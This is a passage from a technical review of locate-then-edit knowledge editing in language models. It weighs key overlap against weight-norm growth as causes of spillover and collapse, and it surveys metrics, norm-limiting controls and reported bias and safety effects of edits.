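If key overlap causes the spillover, failures should cluster among facts with overlapping keys. *EngramEdit* (2026) is an unusually clear test of this. Instead of editing an MLP matrix, the method updates stored vectors that the model looks up by short token sequences, so any two facts either share some of these vectors or share none.

After 5,000 CounterFact edits, 433 facts shared at least one updated vector with another fact, and 48 of the 49 failed edits were among them. The failure rate was 11% for these facts and 0.02% for the rest. Specificity was similar in both groups, so sharing a vector harmed the edits involved but had no visible effect on neighboring facts. Keys in an MLP overlap by degrees, so these rates don't apply directly to ROME or MEMIT.

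Norm growth should affect nearly all prompts, and this can show up in the CounterFact scores. Efficacy measures how often the model prefers the new answer, and specificity measures how often it prefers the old one. If the model's preference no longer depends on the subject, it prefers the new answer equally often in both tests, so the two scores add up to 100.

Liu and colleagues report scores of this kind after long runs of single MEMIT edits:

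| Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Efficacy + specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 50.95 | 50.95 | 49.05 | 100.00 |
| Qwen2.5 | 51.27 | 51.28 | 48.73 | 100.00 |
| GPT-J | 49.47 | 49.54 | 50.54 | 100.01 |

In all three models, the subject of the prompt seems to no longer affect the answer. With local spillover, where an edit works but its new answer also spreads to some of the neighbors, efficacy would stay near 100 while specificity fell, and their sum would stay well above 100. Llama 3 edited with Liu and colleagues' norm-limiting method has a sum of 158.

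The sum measures how widespread the damage is. It can't prove that norm growth caused the damage, because key overlap with thousands of edits could also damage most prompts.

### Leaked answers and broken text

The editor optimizes a residual to produce a particular new answer. A subject whose key overlaps with the edited key receives part of that residual, so a wrong answer about that subject should be recognizable as the new answer.

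*Beyond the Covariance Trap* reports an edit followed by a test on another subject, which the Mayakovsky example lacks. After Qwen2.5-7B was edited to state that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it answered "Tesla CEO Elon Musk" when asked who released the iPhone 11. The raw cosine between the two phones' keys was about 0.5, compared with an average of 0.04 for distinct subjects.

That edit used RoSE, which omits whitening, so the cosine is close to the key overlap as long as the two keys have similar lengths. MEMIT-Merge produced the same mistake, but it uses whitening, so the raw cosine is only a weak guide to its key overlap. The case illustrates content-carrying spillover but doesn't show how often it happens.

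A model with an inflated matrix tends to produce broken text instead. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli give a typical example in which the model repeats a single word over and over. They detect such failures by generating ten texts and measuring the entropy of the words in them, which is low when a few words make up most of the output. The repeated word could come from an edit, so finding an edited answer in the wrong place isn't enough to identify overlap. If overlap is the cause, the answer should appear for subjects with overlapping keys but not for others.

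Attention can also cause a model to give an edited answer to the wrong question. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines prompts that mention the edited subject but ask about something else. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model gave the edited answer in more than half of the test cases. On questions about other facts about the subject, the model gave the edited answer an average probability of 48.4% and the correct answer 3.3%. The paper attributes these errors to later words attending too strongly to the edited subject, and correcting the attention reduced the errors.

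*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes over-attention as the structural basis of ROME and MEMIT edits. In its experiments, a sparse weight mask trained on a small set of edits also recovered the original answers for other edited facts.

This kind of leak needs no overlap between different subjects' keys, because the prompt contains the edited subject. A test for overlap should leave the edited subject out, as CounterFact's standard neighborhood prompts do. Attention may still play a part with such prompts. The overlap would determine which other subjects receive some of the new value, and attention would then carry that value to the answer.

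### The choice of facts and the size of the change

Overlap makes the damage depend on which facts the editor changes. The comparison of shared and separate subjects in *MEMIT-Merge* fits this well, because both sets had the same relations, new answers and number of edits.

If norm growth causes the spillover, edits for the same facts should do more damage when the editor changes the matrix more in total. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports a result that fits this prediction. Sequential editing does worse than batch editing, failing after about 2,000 edits. Key overlaps in the original model don't depend on the order of editing, so they can't explain this gap alone, but faster growth of the matrix norm in sequential runs could.

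This doesn't rule out overlap, because edits to lower layers shift the keys in the layers above, and the overlaps may shift with them.

### Patterns that fit both causes

Some of the most common findings about damaged models fit both causes. One is lower specificity after thousands of edits, because overlap and norm growth both have time to accumulate. Another comes from Hu and colleagues, who applied ROME edits to GPT-J one after another and found that its confidence in the correct answers for unedited facts fell gradually until it forgot them. They attribute this to interference, but Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that the norm of the edited matrix also rises throughout such runs, with ROME, MEMIT and two other editing methods.

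Drift in hidden states doesn't distinguish the two causes either. Liu and colleagues recorded the edited layer's representations for 1,000 factual prompts that were not part of the edits. With MEMIT, the average representation shifted and the spread increased, much more after 500 edits than after 100. When they limited the length of the new values, the representations stayed close to where they had been, so long values contribute to the drift. But each prompt's shift at the matrix is a sum of overlaps times residuals, so either unusually large overlaps or unusually large residuals could produce the same drift.

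A correlation between norm and failure is also weak evidence that norm growth causes the failure. Liu and colleagues plot edit success against the norm during MEMIT runs on Llama 3 and GPT-J, and success declines as the norm rises. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* reports a norm that rose from 105.51 to 20,946.66 in an extreme run without protection. Growth that large is unlikely to be harmless, but any quantity that builds up with each edit will correlate with failure in a run that ends in failure, and the summed interference from overlapping keys also builds up with each edit.

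### How one ROME edit can wreck a model

Norm damage usually comes late, but *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that a single ROME edit could make a model collapse. The study defined collapse as a perplexity above 1,000, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Some CounterFact edits pushed perplexity above this threshold in each of the three models tested.

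Two papers from 2024 traced the problem to the same fault in ROME's code. One is *Rebuilding ROME*. The other is by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, also known as *The Fall of ROME*. ROME is supposed to use the averaged key $\bar k$ throughout. In some places, the code used the key $k_o$ from the prompt without the added random text:

$$\Delta_{\text{code}}=\frac{(v_e-Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{\bar k^\top C^{-1}k_o}$$

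The denominator should contain $\bar k$ twice. Apart from the change in the residual, the code divides the correct update by $p(\bar k,k_o)$, the overlap between two versions of the same subject's key. This does little harm when the two versions are nearly the same, but if they barely overlap, the divisor is close to zero and the update becomes very large.

Yang and colleagues compared edits that caused collapse with 1,000 normal ones. In GPT-2 XL, the average size of the denominator was 0.04 for the collapse cases and 9.60 for the normal ones. Perplexity was about 69 before editing, at most 74 after a normal edit, and 26,085 after the worst collapse case.

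Such an edit affects everything because even unrelated keys overlap slightly with the edited key. In GPT-2 XL, the overlap for a typical unrelated key is about 1/80. If the faulty denominator makes the update 240 times too large, that key's output moves by about three residuals instead of 1/80 of one.

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the collapse cases had one-word subjects at the very start of the prompt. The first token in these models can't attend to any other token, and its keys lie far from those of later tokens. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the subject, the subject's keys looked normal. Llama 3 and Mistral avoided the problem because their tokenizers insert a special token at the start of every text, but they too collapsed when the researchers removed that token. Llama 2 collapsed on only 21 of CounterFact's 21,919 facts. The subjects in those cases all ended in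 a period, and why the edits failed remained unclear.

Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapse. In GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity among the former collapse cases dropped to 71. But the edits then mostly failed, with an efficacy of 5%, because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the unaveraged key. Adding random text to the test prompts raised efficacy to 100%. This is good evidence that overlap matters in general, since an edit barely reaches a key that has little overlap with the edited one, even when both stand for the same subject.

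The collapse matches the norm column of the table in every row except timing. It affects all kinds of prompts, the output is repetitive, and the update is enormous because a fault in handling keys made the norm explode. Early damage therefore points to overlap only if the update is of ordinary size, which is easy to check. When Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli plotted single edits to GPT-J by update norm and entropy, the suspect edits formed a separate cluster with much larger norms.

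Meng and colleagues ran their 10,000 ROME edits to GPT-J in 2022, before anyone had reported the fault, so a few exploding updates may have contributed more to that collapse than the slow accumulation of either kind of damage. In a run of 5,000 sequential edits to the same model, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli's corrected code raised efficacy from 62 to 98 and specificity from 52 to 60. That specificity is still about 20 points below the average for single edits with the same code. The updates also kept growing during the run, though smoothly, so key overlap and weight-norm growth are both still possible causes of the remaining loss.

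## Measuring overlap, norm and damage in the same experiment

An experimenter has to record key overlap, norm growth and damage in the same model to separate the two causes in a run of edits. Hu and colleagues measured overlaps in unedited models, while Liu, Zhu and colleagues, who proposed norm feedback, tracked norms and damage in edited ones. Combining their results is risky because overlaps depend on the model and layer, and norms depend on the editor.

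### Overlap from each edit to each probe

A probe is a prompt about something that the edits should leave alone. The overlap measurement has five steps:

1. Save the key that the editor uses for each edit, at the edited layer and the last token of the subject. For each probe, read the key at the same layer, from the exact prompt that will later test the model.
2. Estimate $C$, the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary keys, from a large sample of text. If the editor adds the keys of earlier edits to $C$, the measurement should include them too.
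3. Compute $p$ from each edit to each probe, and not the other way round, since $p$ is not symmetric.
4. Save each edit residual at the time of the edit. Multiplying the residuals by the overlaps and adding them up gives the predicted shift in the matrix's output for each probe.
5. Run the probes through the edited model and measure the actual shift. If it differs from the prediction, changes in lower layers have altered the probe's key.

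The number of keys sampled in step 2 must be much larger than the dimension of a key, or $C$ cannot be inverted reliably. On text that was not used to estimate $C$, the mean of $p^2$ over ordinary keys should be close to $1/\|z_e\|^2$, where $z_e$ is the whitened edited key. A much larger value means that the estimate of $C$ is too noisy.

Skipping the whitening would give very different overlaps. Hu and colleagues found that in the last layers of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, while the angles between raw keys did not. Overlaps also differ between layers, so an experimenter who uses MEMIT needs a separate set of overlaps for each layer it edits.

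Batch editing needs a different coefficient, because edits with similar keys share the work of changing an output. If the columns of $K$ are the edited keys and those of $R$ are their residuals, a MEMIT update $\Delta$ shifts the output for a probe key $k_j$ by

$$\Delta k_j=R\,c_j,\qquad c_j=K^\top\left(KK^\top+\lambda C\right)^{-1}k_j$$

The vector $c_j$ has one entry per edit, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the editor protects old outputs. With a single edit, $c_j$ is $p$ times a constant below 1.

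Each measured shift should be divided by the length of the original output vector, because these lengths differ between models. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 CounterFact edits in one MEMIT batch and measured the average shift for keys that the edits did not target. At the same $\lambda$, the average shift in the last edited layer was 0.26 for Llama 3, 75 for GPT-2 XL and 90 for Qwen2.5.

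### What each norm measure misses

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of the edited matrix | Overall growth | Values replaced by others of equal length |
| Largest singular value | Strong growth along one direction | Changes along weaker directions |
| Distance from the original weights | Any change, including replaced values | Which keys the change affects |
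| Length of the written values | Norm feedback, at its source | Damage from values of ordinary length |
| Share of the residual stream | An edited layer that outweighs the others | Whether its output grew or the others' shrank |

A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. In a matrix with 1,000 singular values all equal to 1, raising one of them to 11 increases the Frobenius norm by only 6%, from 31.6 to 33.5, but inputs along the corresponding direction now produce outputs 11 times as long. Whether this does harm depends on how often ordinary keys point in that direction.

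The Frobenius norm doesn't change when an edit replaces a value with another of equal length. In the earlier two-by-two example, where (0, 3) replaced (3, 0), this norm stayed at 5 even though the matrix moved a distance of 4.2. The largest singular value rose from 4 to 5 because both columns then pointed the same way, but it would have stayed at 4 if the new value had been (−3, 0). The distance from the original weights is nonzero after either replacement, and in whitened coordinates it is also the typical change in output for ordinary keys.

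A matrix's directions can also rotate without its norm growing. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* therefore compares the strongest directions of the edited matrix with those of the original. During 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, individual directions rotated gradually until they were nearly orthogonal to the originals. But a measure of the whole group's similarity to the originals dropped sharply only after about 1,500 edits, roughly 500 edits after the model's scores had started falling fast.

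The length of the written values is easy to track. Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimated their normal length from trial edits to the unedited model and got about 5.3 for Llama 3 and 63 for GPT-J. A sample of 100 facts gave nearly the same average as one of 2,000. However, spillover comes from the residual, and the length of the written values should not be used as a substitute for the residual's length. If an edit replaces (1, 0) with (−1, 0), both values have length 1 but the residual has length 2.

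### Choosing the probes

Strong overlaps are rare, so a random set of facts will contain few. It is better to compute $p$ for a large pool of facts and choose groups with high, moderate and near-zero overlap. After a long run of edits, each probe has a separate overlap with each edit. A useful summary is the square root of the sum of $p_i^2\|r_i\|^2$ over all edits, which estimates the size of the shift if the residuals point in independent directions.

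At any one checkpoint, all the probes pass through the same edited matrix, so its norm can't by itself explain why some fail and others don't. If failures are concentrated in the high-overlap group, that is evidence that overlap is the cause. If probes with the same overlap coefficients get worse from one checkpoint to the next, longer residuals or the growing weight of the edited layer may be responsible. The groups should start with similar accuracy and confidence in the unedited model, since weakly held facts may fail first regardless of overlap.

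The unedited model also has to know the facts that the locality questions test. Liu, Xu and colleagues asked Llama 3 2,000 locality questions from each of two test sets, CounterFact and ZsRE. Another language model judged that only 51% of its answers on CounterFact and 33% on ZsRE agreed with the reference answers. On the CounterFact questions it got wrong, Llama 3 still scored 81.2 on the usual specificity test, because that test only compares the probabilities of two answers.

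Earlier edits are a separate group of probes, and their overlap sums should start after the edit in question.

General tasks can detect general collapse but can miss smaller damage. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) compares two locality tests on edited versions of Llama 3. One uses questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and even the worst method, ROME, scored only 1.17% below the unedited model. The other uses questions written specifically to test locality, and it showed clearer differences between methods.

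### Floors, ceilings and editors that do nothing

A specificity score should be compared with both the unedited model's score and the score of a model that has lost the facts. In Liu, Zhu and colleagues' CounterFact test, Llama 3 scored 90 before editing and 49, close to the chance level of 50, after MEMIT had severely damaged the model. A rough correction is to subtract 50 from each score. After the batch of 10,000 MEMIT edits described earlier, GPT-J's specificity fell from 83.5 to 73.7, so it kept 88% of its original score but only 71% of its original margin over chance.

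Specificity can fall below 50, because an edited answer that spreads to the neighbors can push it toward zero. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues used ordinary training to fine-tune Llama 3 on the edits, specificity fell to 41, below that of the wrecked MEMIT model. But the fine-tuned model's efficacy was 69, compared with 51 for MEMIT, so it had at least learned some of the edits.

Collapse also raises efficacy. Llama 3 preferred the new answer on 7% of edits before any were made, and on 51% after it collapsed. This distorts the combined editing score, which is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity. The unedited model scores about 12 and the collapsed model about 50. The common collapse threshold of 60 is therefore only about ten points above the score of a model that no longer distinguishes between subjects.

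On tests that require the correct answer to be the model's top choice, a collapsed model scores near zero, but even an unedited model can score low. On ZsRE, Llama 3's specificity was 32 before editing and 0.2 after the MEMIT collapse. A score of 32 after editing therefore means full preservation, even though it is far below 100. UltraEdit, another editor in the comparison, scored 50. Preservation alone can't raise the score above 32, so the editing must have changed how the model answers these questions, perhaps by teaching it the expected format.

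An editor can also get a good locality score by barely editing, so locality comparisons are only fair between editors with similar efficacy, the share of cases in which the model prefers the new answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues compared ten methods on Llama 3, including WISE, which writes edits to a separate memory. WISE raised efficacy on CounterFact from 7.6% to only 18%. It also had by far the best locality, with the model's most probable next token staying the same on 97.7% of prompts about other subjects. The runner-up scored 76.9% on locality, but its efficacy was 96.8%.

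### Comparing the edited model with the original

Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that the reference answers cause the problem. A model may fail an exact-match test because it words a correct answer differently, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Llama 3 matched the reference exactly on only 0.5% of the ZsRE questions it answered correctly.

Scoring each token separately has the opposite problem, because it can give a model credit for answers it doesn't know. The test supplies the earlier words of the reference answer, so after "Massachusetts" a model may well continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Llama 3 got 40.6% of tokens right on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on those it couldn't. All these tests also score each result as simply right or wrong, so they miss gradual changes.

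Their alternative is to compare the model's predictions before and after editing, without any reference answer. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_t P_{\text{before}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{before}}(t)}{P_{\text{after}}(t)}$$

The sum runs over every token $t$ that could come right after the question. The other measure, top-$k$ overlap, is the share of the $k$ most probable next tokens that stay in the top $k$ after editing. An unedited model scores 100% by definition. RLEdit, an editor that badly damaged Llama 3 in the ten-method comparison, scored 49.2 on the usual specificity test but 2.6% on top-1 overlap.

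To test the measures, the researchers varied $\lambda$ from 150 to 1.5 million in MEMIT batches of 2,000 edits. On Llama 3, specificity stayed between 87.1 and 89.7, while top-1 overlap fell from 95.4% to 74.1% and KL divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552 as the protection weakened.

The case against the old test is weaker on other models. Over the same range of $\lambda$, specificity fell from 85.5 to 68.5 on Qwen2.5 and from 77.8 to 68.4 on GPT-2 XL, and specificity ranked the settings almost perfectly. The researchers report that the old tests ranked the ten editors almost at random across the two datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.82 for the new measures. But ZsRE has no two-answer test, so part of that comparison is between two kinds of old score.

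The new measures count every change in the next token, even a harmless change of wording, and they can't show what replaced the original answer. An experiment on the causes of spillover needs that information, because overlap should carry the edited answer to particular subjects. KL divergence can measure how much the output changed on each probe, and the probability of the edited answer can show whether that answer leaked.

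### Bias and refusals after editing

Some spillover does more harm than a wrong fact about a headquarters. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) built a set of 3,516 edits to people's field of work, citizenship, gender, birthplace or native language. They tested MEMIT on five models, and also tested two other methods on one of them, GPT-J.

One test uses prompts about other people for whom the new answer is true. After an edit that changes a Dutch mathematician's native language to English, for example, the model has to complete "The mother tongue of Barack Obama is". The researchers averaged the change in confidence in the correct answer for each combination of demographic group and property. Mistral-instruct did worst, with confidence falling in 10 of 30 combinations for race, 9 of 35 for geographic origin and 3 of 8 for gender. Black, East Asian and Jewish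 people were the most affected racial groups across the models.

Simple leakage through key overlap doesn't explain these drops well. The residual pushes the output toward "English", which is the right answer for Obama, so a positive overlap should make the model more confident in that answer. Negative overlap or broader damage could lower its confidence, but the study did not measure overlaps or norms.

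Another test measures accuracy on a different property of the edited person. After MEMIT edited a person's gender in GPT-J, the model's accuracy on their field of work fell from 24% to 7%. The prompt names the edited person, so the drop isn't evidence of overlap between different people's keys.

Three annotators also compared 252 pairs of texts that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. A positive score means that a flaw was more present after the edit. Sexism scored +0.509 after gender edits, and xenophobia scored +0.172 after citizenship edits. After one edit, GPT-J described a physicist as "a female cat". But most gender edits changed men to women, and most citizenship edits moved Europeans to Asia, the Middle East or Africa, so the edits may have exposed the model's existing bias against these groups without adding to it. Comparing the texts with the unedited model's descriptions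 of real women and of people from those regions would help settle this.

There is less evidence on refusals. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few dozen sequential edits can weaken the safety of Llama 2. It used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, where the model sorts statements into toxic and harmless. Neither test measures whether a model refuses a harmful request. Many scores improved at 100 edits, which the researchers attribute to severe disruption of the model. Guessing could explain this, since it would raise the score of a model that started below chance.

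*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) comes closer by counting harmful responses. The unedited models gave harmful responses at different rates in pseudocode and in ordinary text, and editing widened this gap. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the rate of harmful pseudocode further. The increase was generally smaller in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion version and Mistral.

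A count of zero harmful responses can also be misleading. After 10,000 sequential edits, Li and colleagues' models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters, and such a model would appear safe by this measure. A refusal test should therefore count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately, and include harmless requests to show whether the model has started refusing everything.

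## Controls that hold the weight norm fixed

One way to separate norm growth from key overlap is to stop the growth and see what damage remains. Researchers have tried four kinds of control, and these limit different quantities:

| Control | What it limits | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on weight change | The size of each update | Key overlap, and the length of values that earlier edits have stretched |
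| Rescaling of new values | The length of every new value | The residual, and the direction of the value |
| Multiplication by an orthogonal matrix | The weight norm, exactly | The direction of every output |
| Random noise of equal norm | The distance from the original matrix | Which inputs and outputs the noise reaches |

### Penalizing change

The editor that Gupta and colleagues built, ENCORE, adds a penalty to MEMIT's objective. It chooses the matrix $\hat W$ that minimizes

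$$\lambda_p\|\hat WK_0-W_0K_0\|^2+\|\hat WK_1-V_1\|^2+\lambda_n\|\hat W-W_0\|^2$$

Here $W_0$ is the matrix before the update, the columns of $K_0$ are ordinary keys, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the edited keys and their new values. The first term protects old outputs, the second writes the new facts, and the third penalizes the distance from $W_0$. The solution is still a closed formula:

$$\hat W-W_0=(V_1-W_0K_1)K_1^\top\left(\lambda_pK_0K_0^\top+K_1K_1^\top+\lambda_nI\right)^{-1}$$

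Gupta and colleagues' penalty enters only through $\lambda_nI$, which makes the update smaller but also changes the key overlaps, because it adds to the matrix that whitens the keys. The penalty therefore isn't a pure control for the norm. In an earlier example, the keys (3, 1) and (3, −1) had no overlap when $C$ was diagonal with entries 9 and 1. If a penalty adds 1 to both entries, the overlap becomes 0.29. How much the overlaps change in a real model depends on the scale of its keys, and Gupta and colleagues did not measure this.

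ENCORE's other part is early stopping, which tests a third proposed cause of damage, over-optimized values. It ends the search for a new value about when the new answer becomes the most probable one for every prompt used in the search. With MEMIT on Llama 3, this lowered the average probability of an edited fact from 0.77 to 0.41, slightly below the 0.49 for facts learned in training.

Gupta and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together, with 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100. The overall score combines the first three columns:

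| Llama 3 | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 50.1 | 373 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 57.2 | 561 |
| With norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 71.9 | 367 |
| With both (ENCORE) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 73.7 | 524 |

Plain MEMIT left a model that no longer distinguished between subjects, since its efficacy and specificity added up to about 101. With the norm penalty they added up to 144, so most edits worked again. Early stopping largely restored fluency, but the penalty did not improve it. The text stayed repetitive under the penalty, even though repetition is supposed to be a typical sign of norm growth.

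On the six standard language tasks, by contrast, the penalty preserved the model's abilities for much longer than early stopping did, and Llama 3 needed both methods to hold its scores through all 10,000 edits. Fluency and task scores are both meant to detect general collapse, so an experiment that uses only one of them could reach the wrong conclusion about the penalty.

The results also vary by model. On Llama 2, the penalty alone raised fluency from 443 to 540, while specificity fell from 61.0 to 59.7. On GPT-2 XL, where plain MEMIT still had an efficacy of 94 after 10,000 edits, the penalty raised the overall score only from 74.2 to 74.5. The penalty seems to help mainly when a run would otherwise collapse.

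Whether a run collapses can depend on details of the setup. On the ZsRE test set, Gupta and colleagues' plain MEMIT had an efficacy of 96 after 10,000 edits to Llama 3, and the penalty lowered it to 90. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* reports an efficacy of 0.08 for MEMIT on the same model and test set, with the same batch size and number of edits. A gap that large most likely comes from differences in settings or code, which makes comparisons between papers risky.

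The penalty helped other editors much less. Gupta and colleagues report smaller gains for AlphaEdit and for EMMET, a batch version of ROME, but give figures only for EMMET. AlphaEdit's objective already penalizes large updates, but the weight norm still doubled. On Llama 2, the penalty setting with the best editing score lowered EMMET's specificity from 58.1 to 54.4, and a penalty five times as strong lowered it to 53.7.

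Gupta and colleagues don't establish why specificity falls as the penalty grows, but the algebra may explain it. EMMET forces an exact match between each key and its new value, so a penalty can't shorten the residual and can only change how the update affects other keys. As the penalty grows, whitening matters less and the overlaps approach those of raw keys, which should spread more of each residual to ordinary keys. The falling specificity is consistent with this, but nobody measured the overlaps.

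### Rescaling each new value

Liu, Zhu and colleagues control the written value instead of the update. Their method, Norm-Anchor Scaling, keeps the direction of each new value but changes its length to a fixed reference length $\tau$:

$$v_e\leftarrow\tau\,\frac{v_e}{\|v_e\|}$$

All edits share the same $\tau$, which comes from 1,000 trial edits to the unedited model. Each edit's new value therefore has the typical length for that model, which may differ from the length the same edit would have produced there.

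The lemma on norm growth explains why this works. Without whitening, an edit now changes the squared norm by

$$\frac{\tau^2-\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k_e\|^2}$$

If earlier edits have made the old value longer than $\tau$, the next edit to that key reduces the matrix's norm. The norm can still change, but it stays within bounds.

Liu and colleagues argue that methods that penalize or cap each update can fail because they lack this correction. The new value is the old value plus an adjustment. If the old value is already too long, even a short adjustment can make the new value longer still, and writing it increases the matrix's norm again.

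Rescaling limits the norm but can lengthen the residual, which is the part that reaches overlapping keys. Suppose a key's old value has grown to length 8 and the search adds a correction of length 2 in the same direction. A method that only limits the correction writes a value of length 10, so the numerator in the lemma is 100 − 64 = 36 and the residual has length 2. Rescaling writes a value of length $\tau$, which is about 5.3 for Llama 3, so the numerator is about −36 but the residual has length 2.7.

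If corrections have bounded length and keys keep roughly the same length, each edit can add only a limited amount to the norm. The norm can then grow steadily but not exponentially, so limiting updates should delay collapse more than prevent it. Liu and colleagues' results were consistent with this when they tested ENCORE on single edits from WikiBigEdit, a stream of real changes to the Wikidata database. ENCORE alone collapsed at around 25,000 edits, and its average score after 32,541 edits was 3.8, compared with 63.5 when rescaling was added.

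The main experiment combined rescaling with AlphaEdit and applied all 20,877 edits in the CounterFact stream one at a time:

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, unedited | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 | 568.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 555.2 |
| AlphaEdit with rescaling | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 | 619.7 |
| Qwen2.5, unedited | 12.6 | 15.3 | 86.2 | 338.6 |
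| AlphaEdit | 84.6 | 58.4 | 69.0 | 626.2 |
| AlphaEdit with rescaling | 90.4 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 624.1 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.1 | 17.6 | 83.7 | 622.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 62.7 | 54.6 | 54.7 | 508.7 |
| AlphaEdit with rescaling | 98.7 | 90.7 | 60.8 | 584.6 |

Some of the fluency scores for unedited models look odd. Llama 3's would mean that 20,000 false facts made the model more fluent, which would be surprising. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* gives the unedited model a score of 635.5. Against that baseline, Llama 3 lost only about 16 points after editing. Qwen2.5's unedited score of 338.6 is too low to use as a baseline.

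Rescaling also preserved most of Llama 3's general abilities. Scores on most of the standard language tasks stayed stable through the whole stream of edits, although paraphrase detection declined noticeably. With the older editors, scores on these tasks fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits.

Specificity recovered much less. It was still 29 points below the unedited model on Llama 3, 23 on GPT-J and 13 on Qwen2.5. Llama 3 kept only about a quarter of its original margin over the chance level of 50. Most edits worked and the text was fluent, but the model often rated the edited answer more likely for neighboring subjects too.

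Qwen2.5's loss may be smaller because its edits carried over to rephrased prompts only 55% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama 3 and 91% for GPT-J. A rephrased prompt produces a slightly different key, so an edit that carries over to fewer rephrasings probably affects fewer neighboring subjects too.

Liu and colleagues report another experiment that is better evidence that long values cause collapse. They sorted the first 4,000 CounterFact edits by the size of the write MEMIT would make for each one in the unedited model. With the largest writes first, AlphaEdit's overall score after 1,500 edits was 54.7, compared with 81.8 in the usual order. Rescaling raised the largest-first score to 87.7. Both largest-first runs contain the same facts in the same order, so the overlaps in the original model are the same and the 33-point gap comes from the rescaling.

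For single edits, rescaling makes almost no difference to specificity. Over 1,000 separate edits to Llama 3, MEMIT averaged 88.7 without rescaling and 88.6 with it, while AlphaEdit averaged 86.7 and 86.6. So the large loss in the full stream builds up over many edits, even when the values have normal length.

The exact length also matters little within the normal range. Liu and colleagues set $\tau$ for Llama 3 to five values from 4.6 to 6.0, and the overall score after 4,000 edits stayed between 83.0 and 83.9. But a gain in efficacy could offset a loss of specificity in this combined score.

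### Rotating the matrix

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, keep the norm exactly constant. Instead of adding an update to the matrix $W$, their method MOSE multiplies it from the left by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which can rotate or reflect vectors but never changes their length. By definition, $R^\top R=I$, so

$$\|RW\|^2=\operatorname{tr}(W^\top R^\top RW)=\operatorname{tr}(W^\top W)=\|W\|^2$$

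The singular values don't change either, so neither does the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one. Xu and colleagues think ordinary editing methods fail because the norm and condition number grow.

To find $R$, MOSE makes the same tradeoff as MEMIT between writing new values and preserving old outputs, but it considers only orthogonal matrices. This is a known problem with a closed-form solution. If $A$ holds the current outputs for ordinary and edited keys, and $B$ holds the desired ones, with the ordinary keys weighted by $\sqrt\lambda$, then

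$$BA^\top=U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad R=UV^\top$$

where the first equation is a singular value decomposition.

After 4,000 single CounterFact edits, MOSE had better locality than AlphaEdit on all three models in the study:

| Locality, % | AlphaEdit | MOSE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 78.3 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 84.2 | 91.0 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 74.0 | 85.0 |

Llama 3 also recalled 98.9% of the edited facts after editing with MOSE, compared with 90.2% with AlphaEdit. Xu and colleagues report that the edited models retained 95.73% of their general abilities, which they tested with logical inference, question answering, summarization and sentiment analysis. Results were weaker for edits to the definitions of concepts, with locality of 68.6% on Llama 3.

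Locality in this study is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model gives the same output as before editing. An unedited model scores 100%, so the 89.7% on Llama 3 means that about one output in ten changed. This score isn't comparable with the CounterFact specificity of 60 after rescaling, which is a different measure and comes from a run five times as long.

Comparing MOSE with AlphaEdit doesn't isolate the effect of a constant norm, because MOSE also chooses the layer for each fact and edits the two adjacent layers. Performance dropped when Xu and colleagues edited one predefined layer instead.

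Multiplication also creates a different kind of spillover. An additive edit changes another key's output in proportion to the overlap between the keys. MOSE changes it from $Wk_j$ to $RWk_j$, so what matters is whether the two keys have similar outputs. Take the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a weight matrix maps the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), and an edit has to change the first output to (0, 1). An additive edit without whitening does this and leaves the second output unchanged, because the keys are orthogonal. Rotating the outputs by a quarter turn also produces the required value, but it moves the second output from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). The weight norm is the same after either edit.

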